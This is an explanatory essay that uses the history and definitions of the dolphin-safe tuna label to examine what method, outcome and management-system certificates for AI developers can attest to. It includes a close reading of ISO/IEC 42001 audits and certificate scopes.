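# Certifying AI developers by method: lessons from the dolphin-safe tuna label

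## What the tuna label says and why it is compared with AI certificates

The dolphin-safe label is a mark on cans of tuna, though European brands often write "dolphin friendly" instead. In the United States, where the label began in 1990, it mainly means that the boat did not, at any point on the voyage, close its net around dolphins to catch the tuna swimming beneath them. That is a claim about how the crew fished, and it does not by itself establish that no dolphins died. The label is sometimes described as if it did. *Dolphin-Safe Tuna Rules Just Got Tougher* (Hall, 2016) called the little dolphin on the can "an assurance that no dolphins were killed".

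A safety certificate for a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) could work the same way. An auditor might confirm that the company tested its models before release, kept records and followed its own published rules. A hospital or ministry that buys a model would like to conclude from this that the model is safe. The tuna label is a useful case for working out when such a conclusion holds, because it has more than three decades of history, including a good deal of research on how the fishing affects dolphins and a long trade dispute over the label's terms.

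### How a dolphin set works

A purse seine is a wall of netting that a boat draws around a school of fish and then closes at the bottom, like a drawstring bag. A tuna seine is about a mile long and 600 feet deep, according to the National Research Council's *Dolphins and the Tuna Industry* (1992). Floats hold the top edge, called the corkline, at the surface, while lead or chain pulls the bottom edge down. When the crew finds a school, it releases a skiff, which holds one end of the net while the main vessel circles the fish and returns to the skiff. The crew then closes the bottom of the net by hauling in a line that runs through rings along its lower edge. It pulls most of the net back aboard, crowding the fish into a small sack of reinforced mesh, and scoops them out.

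The hard part of tuna fishing is finding the fish. Crews can look for a school disturbing the surface or for tuna gathered under a floating log. In the eastern tropical Pacific, from Mexico to Peru and far out to sea, they can also look for dolphins, because large yellowfin tuna there swim with herds of spotted and spinner dolphins. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to a thick layer of water with very little oxygen beneath the warm surface layer, which keeps the tuna near the surface, and adds that travelling together may lower the risk from predators for the tuna, the dolphins or both. NOAA Fisheries, the US agency in charge of the label, describes the bond as not clearly understood in *Dolphin-Safe FAQs and the "Official Mark"*. Dolphins are useful to fishermen because they must surface to breathe, which makes them easy to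 spot, and because the tuna beneath them are large, fetch a better price and stay with them even during a chase.

A dolphin set is a haul that deliberately uses this bond. The crew locates the herd, once with binoculars and now mainly with radar and a helicopter. Speedboats chase the dolphins towards the vessel, bunch them together and circle at the mouth of the net until it closes. The net now holds tuna and perhaps hundreds of dolphins. To let the dolphins out, the captain stops hauling partway and puts the vessel into reverse, a manoeuvre that fishermen call backdown. The net stretches into a long channel, the corkline at the far end sinks a metre or more, and the dolphins there slip out over it while the tuna stay deeper. The dolphins could jump the corkline unaided, as the National Research Council notes, but for some reason they do not.

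Dolphins suffocate when a flipper or beak catches in the mesh, or when loose netting billows over them. *Guidelines for Reducing Porpoise Mortality in Tuna Purse Seining*, a US government technical report, says that most of the deaths happen during backdown. Night sets are more deadly. Ballance and colleagues report that in a sample of 20,722 dolphin sets from 1979 to 1988, night sets made up a tenth of the total but accounted for 30% of the deaths. In the worst cases, whole schools of panicked dolphins drowned together.

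NOAA Fisheries puts the total at over six million dolphin deaths between 1959 and 1976. The National Research Council estimated that by the early 1990s, after years of better nets and training, only about 0.5% of encircled dolphins were injured or killed, almost all of them in a small number of bad sets. Most dolphin sets killed none, so a rule against the method excludes tuna that a rule against the deaths would allow.

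### From an undercover film to a federal label

Friends of the Earth's *The death of dolphins* (2012) recounts that in 1987 an activist named Sam LaBudde took a job as a cook on the *Maria Luisa*, a Panamanian tuna boat, and brought a video camera. US national television showed his footage of dolphins dying in the nets. In April 1988 several environmental groups together urged shoppers to boycott the big companies' tuna. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *United States consumers boycott tuna to protect dolphins, 1988-1990* describes the next two years, when activists circulated petitions on university campuses, disrupted a shareholder meeting, and picketed the offices of Heinz, which owned the StarKist brand.

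Heinz gave way on 12 April 1990, when its StarKist brand announced that it would buy no tuna "caught in association with dolphins". Within hours Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea, the other two big American brands, made similar promises. Deseret News' *Tuna canners net praise with dolphin policy* reported that the president of Heinz cited consumers' concern for the environment and warned that a can might cost a couple of cents more. Bumble Bee said that its cans would carry a dolphin-safe label within three months, which put the label on the shelves before any law defined it. Some campaigners were wary. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described a rally a few days later where protesters held placards that read "Why Trust Them Now?" while collecting signatures in support of the companies.

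Later that year Congress gave the label a legal meaning in the *Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act*. The Act does not forbid the sale of all tuna from dolphin sets. It makes a false dolphin-safe label a violation of the general US law against deceptive business practices. For large purse-seine vessels in the eastern tropical Pacific, the original test was that the boat had made no dolphin set during the entire trip, with an observer on board to verify it. The law as it now stands has a further condition, that no dolphin died or suffered serious injury in the particular hauls from which the tuna came. (A rival label, under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, or AIDCP, allows dolphin sets as long as the observer sees no death or serious injury.)

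The Act's wording refers to both method and result. It prohibits labels that falsely suggest "a method of fishing that is not harmful to dolphins", and one of its findings is that consumers want to know about the "effect" of the harvest. The US label therefore combines a rule about method, which is the main part, with a condition about results that covers only some of the hauls on a trip.

### Who certifies what

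*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. It distinguishes four parties. The applicant controls what is being certified and wants the certificate, an assessor examines it, a certifier issues the certificate, and an audience relies on it. For American tuna, the applicant is roughly the canner or importer, the assessor is the observer on the boat, NOAA Fisheries runs the only verification programme that the US government recognises, and the audience is the shopper. One party can hold more than one role. A company that certifies itself is both applicant and certifier, which Cihon and colleagues identify as a conflict of interest, and a captain who signs for his own catch is in a similar position.

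For AI, the applicant of most interest is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A safety framework is such a developer's published rules for testing its models and acting on dangerous results. These structured tests, called evaluations, check what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it deceives its users. The assessor might be an outside auditor, and the certifier a government agency or a standards body. The audience would include corporate customers, regulators and perhaps rival developers.

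Certificates also differ in what the assessor has to examine. A method certificate covers stated practices, such as a crew making no dolphin sets or a developer running a given list of evaluations before release. An outcome certificate requires someone to measure a result, such as dolphin deaths in a year or the share of dangerous requests that a model obeys, and compare it with a limit. A management-system certificate means that the company has procedures for setting, following and reviewing its own rules, but it can leave the content of those rules largely to the company. The best-known examples come from the International Organization for Standardization, whose ISO 14001 standard covers environmental management. This kind of certificate is the least directly tied to the harm, but Cihon and colleagues cite studies that found that holding ISO 14001 correlated with having real environmental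 practices in place, and that those practices correlated with better environmental performance.

### Why the buyer cannot check

Buyers can't tell from a can of tuna how the crew caught the fish. Someone at the dock may get a hint from the catch, since dolphin sets bring in larger and more mature fish than other methods do, but the hint is gone once the cannery has cut the fish up. Cihon and colleagues use the term "Potemkin attribute", after the sham villages of Russian legend, for a property that outsiders can't identify without inside information. How a producer made something is a standard case, and their AI examples include whether a developer followed its ethical principles and how extensively it tested a system before release.

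They contrast Potemkin attributes with credence attributes, which outsiders can detect, but only through repeated observation or at great expense. Bias in an AI system is a credence attribute, because a single rejected loan applicant cannot tell whether a model is biased, but an organisation that collects thousands of decisions can.

A tuna buyer can see neither the fishing method nor the harm, because a dead dolphin leaves no trace in the can. Many of an AI model's failures, by contrast, occur in the product itself, where customers and researchers can run into them. To that extent, an AI buyer is better placed than a tuna buyer. The advantage shrinks for failures that are rare or that appear only under conditions no outsider has tried. For those failures, a buyer would most want to rely on the developer's own testing, but that testing, like the fishing method, is a Potemkin attribute, which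 can't be verified by examining the product.

### Two ways for a certificate to fail

A product can carry a certificate even though its producer did not meet the criteria. Cihon and colleagues, borrowing from management research, call this symbol-substance decoupling. The tuna trade had a dispute about this almost immediately. By December 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported, environmentalists were questioning Bumble Bee's practices. The company and Earth Island Institute, a leader of the boycott, had attacked each other in full-page newspaper advertisements, and Bumble Bee's executives insisted that they met the new standards. If any tuna from a dolphin set had gone into a dolphin-safe can, that can was a case of symbol-substance decoupling, and shoppers had no way to find out. Ebersole (2021), in *How 'dolphin safe' is canned tuna, really?*, reported that all three big brands were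 still facing claims that they misled their customers. Cihon and colleagues give the AI example of "ethics washing", where a company proclaims ethical principles but does not enforce them in its own work.

A certificate can also be true and still do little good. In means-ends decoupling, the producer meets every criterion, but meeting them doesn't achieve the certificate's purpose. The day after the canners' pledge, Deseret News quoted August Felando, president of the American Tunaboat Association, predicting that foreign boats would keep fishing as before and sell to buyers outside the United States. By December, an Earth Island campaigner was telling the Los Angeles Times that Italian canneries were buying up the cheap yellowfin caught by setting nets around dolphins. The label on every can sold in the United States could be accurate while the same boats kept netting dolphins and sold their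 tuna in other countries.

Whether the Italian purchases mean the label failed depends on its purpose. The Act's finding about consumers fits the purpose of letting Americans avoid paying for tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins, which the purchases don't affect. Many of the campaigners plainly wanted the label to save dolphins. If that was its purpose, the purchases count heavily against it, though perhaps not decisively, because dolphin deaths in the fishery were falling in those same years.

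Cihon and colleagues describe three mistakes that lead to means-ends decoupling. The criteria may be too uniform for the circumstances, they may move the harm elsewhere (the "waterbed effect", which fairly describes the Italian trade), or they may be so rigid that they keep people from finding a better solution. Their AI example of uniform criteria is a rule requiring developers to use a certain dataset because it represents different groups of people well. Once a better dataset is available, a developer who follows the rule has a worse system than one who switches to the new dataset.

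The remedies differ as well. Against false certificates Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence and do not rely on the applicant's paperwork. None of that helps with criteria that miss their purpose. A hundred honest observers would only confirm, very reliably, that the crews had followed a rule that did not work. It makes sense, then, to ask what a rule achieves before asking who checked it, and a reader of any method certificate can take the questions in this order:

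1. What exactly did the certifier attest to: a method, a measured result or a management system? For AI developers this includes finding out which certificates and audits exist at all.
2. Does following the method reduce the harm that the buyer cares about, and how does anyone know?
3. Where does the harm persist even when everybody follows the method?
4. Who saw the method followed, and who paid them? The difference between what is written on the certificate and what someone independent of the producer has established is the verification gap.
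5. Given the answers, what may a buyer or a regulator conclude, and what do they still have to find out for themselves?

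## Choosing what to certify: the method, the result or the management system

"Dolphin safe" has two official definitions, one for the US label and one for the AIDCP label. Most dolphin sets now meet the AIDCP definition, but none meet the US one. The countries that fish the eastern tropical Pacific have argued about these definitions since the 1990s, and much of the argument also applies to certifying AI developers.

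### Two definitions and four hauls

For large purse seiners in the eastern tropical Pacific, the US label requires that no net was intentionally set on dolphins during the trip and that no dolphin was killed or seriously injured in the haul. eCFR's *Dolphin Safe Tuna Labeling* defines these boats as those that can carry more than 400 short tons of fish. One intentional set on dolphins disqualifies the trip's entire catch, including fish from hauls with no dolphin in sight. If a dolphin dies in a haul where the crew had not meant to encircle dolphins, only that haul is disqualified, as long as its fish go into a separate storage well.

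The AIDCP label, which the agreement's member countries created in 2001, has no rule covering the whole trip. Ballance and colleagues explain that the observer on board assesses each haul just before the crew scoops out the tuna, and the haul passes if the observer has seen no dolphin killed or seriously injured. A catch can pass even if the boat encircled several hundred dolphins to get it. Only boats with a dolphin mortality limit can use the label. This limit is a yearly cap on the dolphins that one boat may kill before it has to stop making dolphin sets. A boat that never fishes on dolphins, and so never asked for a limit, can't use the label.

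Suppose that a boat with such a limit makes four hauls.

| Haul | US label, if the boat makes only this haul on the trip | US label, if the boat makes all four hauls on one trip | AIDCP label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dolphins present | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dolphins encircled, all released alive | No | No | Yes |
| Dolphins encircled, and the observer sees one die | No | No | No |
| Dolphins encircled; a calf loses its mother in the chase and dies later, unseen | No | No | Yes |

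The US label excludes every dolphin set, so it excludes the haul with the lost calf even though nobody noticed the calf. The AIDCP label accepts the haul because it relies on what the observer saw. If someone had seen the crew release the calf alone, the haul would also have failed under the American definition of injury, because NOAA Fisheries' *Dolphin-Safe Captain's Training Course* lists releasing a dependent calf by itself as a serious injury. Biologists have evidence that calves are lost this way, but no firm count.

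In 2021, 96.5% of dolphin sets had no recorded dolphin deaths, up from 46.1% in 1987, according to figures reproduced in *Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) 4th Surveillance Audit Report* (Blyth-Skyrme, Alvarez and Watt, 2023). Ballance and colleagues report that dolphin sets brought in about 61% of the yellowfin that purse seiners caught in the eastern Pacific in 2018. So the choice of definition probably determines whether more than half of that catch counts as dolphin-safe.

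The American method rule depends on what counts as "intentionally" setting a net on dolphins, which NOAA Fisheries judges by when the crew releases the skiff. If somebody sees a dolphin in the path of the net before then and the crew sets anyway, it is a dolphin set. If the dolphin turns up afterwards, the capture is accidental and the tuna can still carry the label, provided that no dolphin is killed or seriously injured. NOAA wrote this guidance for captains in other fisheries than that of the large seiners in the eastern tropical Pacific, whose captains are exempt from the course. The condition about deaths and injuries matters only for accidental captures, because the method rule already excludes tuna from deliberate ones. For one kind of gear, the large-scale driftnet, the regulation has no outcome condition, and tuna from a vessel engaged in that kind of fishing can never carry the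 label, even if no dolphin was harmed.

### The fight over the definition

Under the 1990 definition, American shoppers overwhelmingly chose labelled tuna, and foreign sellers who would not change their fishing methods soon lost their American customers. The fullest account of what followed is Chief Judge Mary Schroeder's opinion for the federal appeals court for the western states in *Earth Island Institute v. Hogarth* (Schroeder, 2007). The sellers, mostly from Mexico and South America, lobbied for a looser definition. Their governments had agreed in 1992 to put more observers on boats and limit dolphin deaths on each boat. In the Panama Declaration of 1995, twelve nations, including the United States, agreed to make such limits binding. In return, the American delegation agreed to ask Congress for a label that would cover dolphin sets in which nobody saw a dolphin killed or seriously injured.

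Congress would not grant this on trust. The law it passed in 1997 made the change depend on whether the chasing and netting was having a "significant adverse impact" on any depleted dolphin stock. It told the Secretary of Commerce to find out by means of three studies:

- a review of research on stress, with three years of necropsies (post-mortem examinations) on dolphins from commercial boats;
- a one-year review of historical data on the dolphin populations;
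- an experiment in which researchers would repeatedly chase and capture dolphins.

An initial finding was due by March 1999 and a final one by the end of 2002.

The initial finding, in April 1999, was that there was "insufficient evidence" of a significant impact. Environmental groups sued, and two courts rejected the finding, in 2000 and 2001. The appeals court held that Congress had asked a yes-or-no question and that the department could not treat a lack of evidence as a "no". On 31 December 2002 William Hogarth of NOAA issued the final finding, that there was no significant impact. This immediately changed the legal definition, leaving only the condition about the haul (Federal Register, 2004), which is very nearly the AIDCP test. Earth Island Institute and its allies sued the same day. A district court put the change on hold in April 2003 and struck down the finding in 2004, and Schroeder's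 court upheld that decision in 2007.

To support its case, the government added the recorded deaths to a minimum estimate for calves separated from their mothers. The total was a third of the number that the stocks could lose each year and still recover. The chase might have caused other harms, but nobody had shown that they were large enough to delay recovery. In many fields, a regulator with that evidence would let the activity continue. Schroeder answered that Congress had put the burden of proof on the other side, so the old definition stood unless the studies showed that the fishing was not doing significant harm.

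The studies could not show this. NOAA had calculated that it needed to examine 300 dolphins from each of two stocks, but it examined only 56 in total. The chase experiment was also too small to support conclusions about whole populations. Schroeder also found that politics had influenced the result. In talking points prepared on 11 December 2002, NOAA staff wrote that a finding of no significant impact "is not supported by the science". A new version five days later discussed foreign policy at greater length and expressed confidence that the agency could "package either decision" as good for conservation.

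She thought there was a "strong likelihood" that the fishery was harming the dolphins, but she did not rule that it was. She threw out the finding, which left the 1990 rule in place, and struck out the district judge's broader order that the government keep the label off tuna caught with purse seines. The American definition has therefore survived because the question of whether the fishery harms the dolphins was left open. The trip rule would still lapse under the regulation if NOAA published a valid finding of no significant impact, but that seems unlikely soon, since the last survey to estimate the size of the dolphin populations was in 2006.

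The best argument on the merits for the looser label, which holds even if the chase harms dolphins, is that the stricter label could lead to more dolphin deaths. American boats had almost entirely given up dolphin sets by the early 1990s. The boats that still made them belonged to countries that had accepted limits and observers largely to get back into the American market. According to Ballance and colleagues, some of those governments warned that support for the agreement might fade if the market stayed closed. The fear was reasonable, but the record so far is against it. Blyth-Skyrme and colleagues report that recorded dolphin deaths across all fleets fell from 975 in 2014 to 729 in 2021, long after the Americans had gone back on what their partners took to be a promise.

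The best argument on the other side is that the "dolphin safe" label may be false even when the observer is honest and attentive, because chasing and netting dolphins may injure them in ways an observer can't see. Earth Island Institute also objects that the AIDCP programme permits up to 5,000 dolphin deaths a year while calling the fishing dolphin safe. This objection is a little unfair, because tuna from a haul with an observed death can't carry the label and actual deaths are far below the ceiling. But a boat can kill dolphins in one haul and sell tuna from the next as dolphin safe, and some shoppers would want to know that.

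The two sides mainly disagree about how much harm to dolphins the observer misses. If it is very little, the AIDCP label is better, because it certifies the result shoppers care about and gives the captain a reason to be careful, but if it is a lot, only a rule against the method will keep tuna caught with unseen harm from getting the label. Mexico continued the dispute at the World Trade Organization, where the argument was mostly about whether the United States held tuna from other oceans to an equally strict standard.

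### A certificate for the whole fishery

A third kind of certificate has also covered dolphin sets. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a non-profit organisation, licenses an ecolabel for seafood. An independent firm assesses the fishery as a whole against the MSC standard, which covers the state of the fish stocks, the effects on other species and the quality of the management. The label therefore certifies partly the outcome and partly the management system. In September 2017 the Pacific Alliance for Sustainable Tuna, four companies that make up over 90% of Mexico's yellowfin and skipjack industry, received the certificate. Their boats make about 6,000 dolphin sets a year.

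The conservation group WWF had objected and told seafood buyers not to regard the fishery as sustainable, according to SeafoodSource's *WWF finds recent tuna certification "deeply troubling"* (2017). The case for the certificate rested on the observer aboard every boat and the crews' aim of releasing every dolphin alive. In *A Mexican milestone for tuna* (2019), MSC defended the decision, citing exactly the kind of improvement the programme exists to reward. The certificate was to last five years, on conditions that included a large investment in surveys of the dolphin populations.

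The full survey had still not taken place when auditors visited in 2022. Researchers had tested a ship and drones for two weeks in November 2019. The drones could not stay up long enough, the camera resolution was too low, one drone was lost, and only one pilot could fly them properly. Covid-19 then prevented a second trial. The international tuna commission, which had not met in person since the pandemic began, had not yet funded a proposed study of mothers and calves. Blyth-Skyrme and colleagues, who carried out the audit, found that all six conditions on dolphins were behind schedule. They attributed much of the delay to the pandemic and recommended that the fishery stay certified.

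The fishery did not stay certified for long. MSC lists a notice of intent to suspend the certificate on 1 February 2023, the suspension on 7 March and the withdrawal on 8 March. Mereghetti (2023), in *Amid dolphin concerns, MSC to suspend Mexican tuna fishery's certification*, reported that the fishery had failed to produce a corrective action plan, with its certificate about to expire. In November 2026 MSC listed the fishery's dolphin-set yellowfin in its Improvement Program. Fisheries in that programme are not certified and may not use the ecolabel, but they have committed to entering assessment within five years of joining, and an independent assessor checks their progress.

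Neither Congress nor the MSC's assessors knew how the dolphin populations were doing. Congress withheld the label until somebody supplied that information, whereas the assessors granted the certificate and asked for the information afterwards. The fishery then held its certificate for five and a half years without supplying it. Conditions of this kind can get work done, though. The same audit closed all ten remaining conditions on sharks and rays, after the companies had trained more than a thousand skippers and crew in handling them. The share of silky sharks released alive rose from 51% in 2018 to 67% in 2021. The work that stalled depended on outside scientists, an expensive survey and an international commission.

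### The same choice for AI developers

A developer could seek three kinds of certificate about biological weapons. A method certificate might attest that outside biologists ran a specified set of evaluations before release. An outcome certificate might attest that testers who tried to get dangerous help from the model succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. A management-system certificate might attest that the company has a written procedure for choosing its tests, that a named person can stop a release, and that somebody reviews the procedure every year.

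The main argument for certifying methods or management is that the worst outcomes are rare, delayed and hard to measure. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For once in a million, the tester needs about three million, and the attempts have to resemble what real users will do. Outcomes are much easier to measure in the tuna fishery. The Mexican fleet made 5,830 dolphin sets in 2021 with an observer on every boat, and the observers recorded 467 deaths, enough to estimate the rate of observed deaths quite well. Even there, NOAA fell far short of the sample it needed to measure unobserved deaths. With AI, somebody who learns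 something dangerous from a model may not act on it for years, and the developer may never hear of it.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) compares three regulatory strategies: prescribing a technology, setting a limit on results, and requiring firms to plan for the risk themselves. It argues that required planning works best where firms differ a good deal and results are hard to monitor. One of its cases is food safety, where each company has to work out where contamination could enter its process and how to control it. Tuna seiners all use much the same net in much the same way, so one rule about dolphin sets can fit them all. AI developers, however, change their techniques within months. Coglianese and Colton Crum's *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) concludes that AI is too varied and changeable for fixed barriers, and that firms should have to manage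 their own risks under supervision.

The problem with certifying the management system is that nobody quite knows what good management consists of, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged. A developer could have an exemplary procedure for reviewing its safety thresholds every quarter and still set them too high, and an auditor who checked only that the reviews took place would pass the developer.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2024) examined how specific requirements should be. A rule such as "run this evaluation by this protocol" is clear and easy to enforce, but it goes out of date quickly and encourages box-ticking. A principle such as "systems should be safe and secure" lasts longer but is harder to enforce, because somebody has to judge what it means in each case. They recommended starting with principles under close supervision, building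 up the regulator's expertise, and moving towards rules as people learn what works. This assumes that developers currently know more about safety practices than anybody else, which is probably true, and that the regulator can supervise them closely, which would be hard for a new agency. A certifier has the same difficulty, because it can check a rule against the developer's logs but needs staff whose judgement is as good as the developer's to certify compliance with a principle.

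The case for outcome rules is that they are based on the result that matters and leave people free to find better ways of achieving it. The tuna fishery supports this rather well, since fishermen invented the most important ways of saving dolphins. A San Diego captain is thought to have been the first to use backdown on a dolphin set, in 1959. After a meeting of captains in 1970, Harold Medina put a panel of finer mesh into the part of the net where dolphins tended to get entangled, and by 1973 about 60–70% of American seiners had fitted one voluntarily. Ballance and colleagues credit the later mortality limits with rewarding this sort of care, because a captain who killed few dolphins could go on fishing. The US label gives no such reward, since it treats a captain who sets on dolphins and kills none the same as one who drowns fifty. Cihon and colleagues' warning about rigid criteria applies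 here too, because a developer with a more revealing test than the one on the certifier's list would get no credit for it.

A certifier can soften this by letting developers substitute a method that the assessor agrees is equivalent. That brings back the need for expert judgement, but only for the exceptions.

The more serious objection to an outcome rule is that the measured result may not be the one that matters. The AIDCP label covers only observed deaths, so it doesn't count lost calves. A limit on successful attacks likewise covers only the attacks that testers thought to try. Outcome limits are still useful for common, visible failures, such as a model obeying plainly dangerous requests. The rate of these failures is practical to measure, and a buyer should be suspicious of a certificate that reports only procedures for them. For rare, severe failures, a certifier may be able to vouch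 honestly only for procedures.

### Whether safety can be certified at all

Some critics would reject all three kinds of certificate if the word "safe" appears on them. A can of tuna has one use and the way the fish were caught can no longer change, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed use and keeps changing after release. The developer updates it, and customers give it new instructions, retrain it on their own data or connect it to their email and bank accounts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model. Their example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into giving away a password. Its text can be identical to an honest business message, and the harm comes from the link or attachment that the sender adds. A model asked to write the text has no information about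 what the sender will add.

The argument is strong against a certificate that calls a model safe without qualification, but weaker against narrower ones. A certifier can specify the model version, the uses assessed and an expiry date, and can require a new assessment after any large change. The MSC similarly issues certificates for five years and conducts audits during that term. Some properties also carry over from one use to another. If a model cannot provide useful information about making a pathogen, that is true in a bank as well as in a school, at least until a customer retrains it or gives it a search engine. A certificate about the developer's conduct, like the tuna label, covers past events. If the company ran its tests before release, that remains true whatever a customer later does with the model.

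A certifier who starts with a method rule because nobody can yet measure the result should decide in advance what would replace it. The 1997 tuna law did this by naming the studies that could end the method rule, setting dates for them, and keeping the stricter definition in force if the studies did not justify a change. A certificate for AI developers could require testing by outsiders until specified research had shown that some cheaper measurement predicts the harm well enough. The weakness of the tuna law was that it gave the decision to a department that also had to consider relations with Mexico. Someone with no stake in the answer should decide whether an AI developer still needs outside testers.

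## Reading the certificates and audits that exist for AI developers

Most of the largest AI developers already hold a certificate for how they manage AI, and from 2028 Illinois will require the biggest of them to hire an auditor every year. Neither confirms that a model is safe. To find out what a scheme does confirm, a buyer can ask what it covers, who the assessor was, which criterion they applied, what evidence they saw, how long the result lasts and what the holder may claim in public.

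On tuna from a large seiner in the eastern tropical Pacific, the US dolphin-safe label covers the fish in the can. An observer on board checked whether the crew followed the label's rules on setting nets around dolphins and on dolphin deaths. The result never expires, because how the crew caught the fish can't change, and the canner may print "dolphin safe" on the product. Scope, checks and expiry take longer to explain for AI developers' certificates and audits, and the permitted claim is usually narrower.

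### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, published it in December 2023. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard contains a checklist of controls but does not mandate specific ones. Each company records the controls that apply to it in a statement of applicability. At the end of the process, the company receives a management-system certificate.

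Private firms, not ISO, carry out the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the firms. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces the rules for these firms in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In stage 1 of the two-stage audit, the auditors read the company's documents to understand how it designed its management system. In stage 2 they check whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. They interview staff, watch people work and go through records. They see only a sample, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so.

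Besides checking that the paperwork exists, the auditors must determine whether the company has identified the controls it needs, given its risk assessment, and whether it has achieved its objectives for the system. A company could therefore lose its certificate over a careless risk assessment. But the company sets those objectives itself, and the standard does not limit how often a model may fail.

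The independence rules are fairly strict. The certifier may not advise its client on AI management, carry out the client's internal audits or outsource the certification work. Someone other than the auditors must make the final decision. The expertise requirements are more modest. An auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least a year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's business. Such a team could check whether a developer ran its planned tests but might struggle to judge their quality.

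Before the audit, the company tells the certifier about any records, source code or raw data it considers too sensitive to show. The certifier decides whether it can still do an adequate audit. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants access. The rule is reasonable, but the certificate does not have to mention what the auditors did not see.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return for surveillance audits in the first and second years, and a recertification audit is due in the third. Between visits, the company must report major changes, for example to its ownership, key managers or procedures. The examples do not include the release of a new model, so a developer could release several models between visits under the same certificate.

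The rules on publicising an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are stricter than those for the tuna label. A holder may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that people could take as certifying the product. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A developer may announce that it holds the certificate, but may not present one of its models as certified.

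### Who holds it, and for what

CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders. Their scopes differ a good deal:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives the scope as its consumer and business AI products and models, in its role as an AI producer and provider.
- **Anthropic.** Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, an accredited certifier, had certified its AI management system, but named no products. A help page from Anthropic lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work.
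- **Google.** The certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
- **Microsoft.** Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Microsoft has also obtained certification for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.
- **Amazon.** The original certificate covered four services, among them Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings.
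- **IBM.** The scope is the Granite family of language models.

OpenAI's scope is the broadest of these and explicitly includes its models, but the public description is a single sentence. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a table showing which audits cover which products, with no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Google's list does not show whether the auditors visited Google DeepMind, the laboratory that trains the Gemini models. Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard but gives no scope. A buyer should ask for the certificate itself, which Anthropic and Microsoft both offer through their online compliance portals.

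Announcements can also make the certificate sound like a finding about the model. Anthropic listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of the framework that the certificate validates. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that Anthropic has procedures for such testing and that sampled records show people following them, but a hurried reader might conclude that Schellman had verified how Claude behaves.

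Clean audit results are hard to interpret. Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, report that IBM completed the process in under three months with no non-conformities (failures to meet a requirement). IBM may well have excellent practices, or any large company used to this kind of audit may be able to pass quickly, and a buyer cannot tell which from the certificate.

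### One scope statement, line by line

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is a good document for a buyer to practice reading, because its scope statement is public and fairly long. A-LIGN, a certifier, issued it to Automation Anywhere, which sells software that automates business tasks.

A-LIGN certified Automation Anywhere's management system. The products come after the word "supporting", so they are what the system is for. The list covers all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers, including AI agents, its own "homegrown" models and large language models from outside suppliers such as Azure OpenAI and AWS Bedrock. At most, the auditor examined how the company manages its use of OpenAI's models, though someone skimming the list might think the auditor had examined the models themselves.

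The next lines limit the scope to products that run on cloud servers managed by Automation Anywhere, so a customer who installs the software on its own machines should ask whether the certificate applies. The company's roles are "AI Provider" and "AI User". OpenAI also claims the role of producer. Automation Anywhere does not, even though its scope includes homegrown models, so a buyer of those models should ask whether the audit covered their training.

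The certificate lists one location, the headquarters in San Jose. Development, data science and security are fully included there, while senior management, legal and procurement are "Restricted Inclusions", a term the certificate doesn't define. The certificate is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. A careful buyer most needs the statement of applicability, because it lists the controls, but the certificate gives only its version number (1.2) and date. In the small print, A-LIGN says that the certificate does not imply certification of the company's products, processes or services, in scope or not.

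A certificate under the same standard can cover much less. LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2025) for the Manchester firm ANS Group covers ANS's role as a user of Copilot, a tool that another company makes, and its support, consulting and training for customers. ANS and OpenAI can both truthfully say they have ISO/IEC 42001 certification. LRQA also disclaims liability to anyone who relies on the certificate without having signed a contract with LRQA, which would include most of ANS's customers.

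Buyers should also check the certifier's accreditation. CEPA reports that the UK's accreditation service approved its first certifier for this standard, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026. LRQA issued the ANS certificate four months earlier, so it did not yet have UK accreditation for the standard, though another country's accreditation body may have approved LRQA.

### A mark for licensed training data

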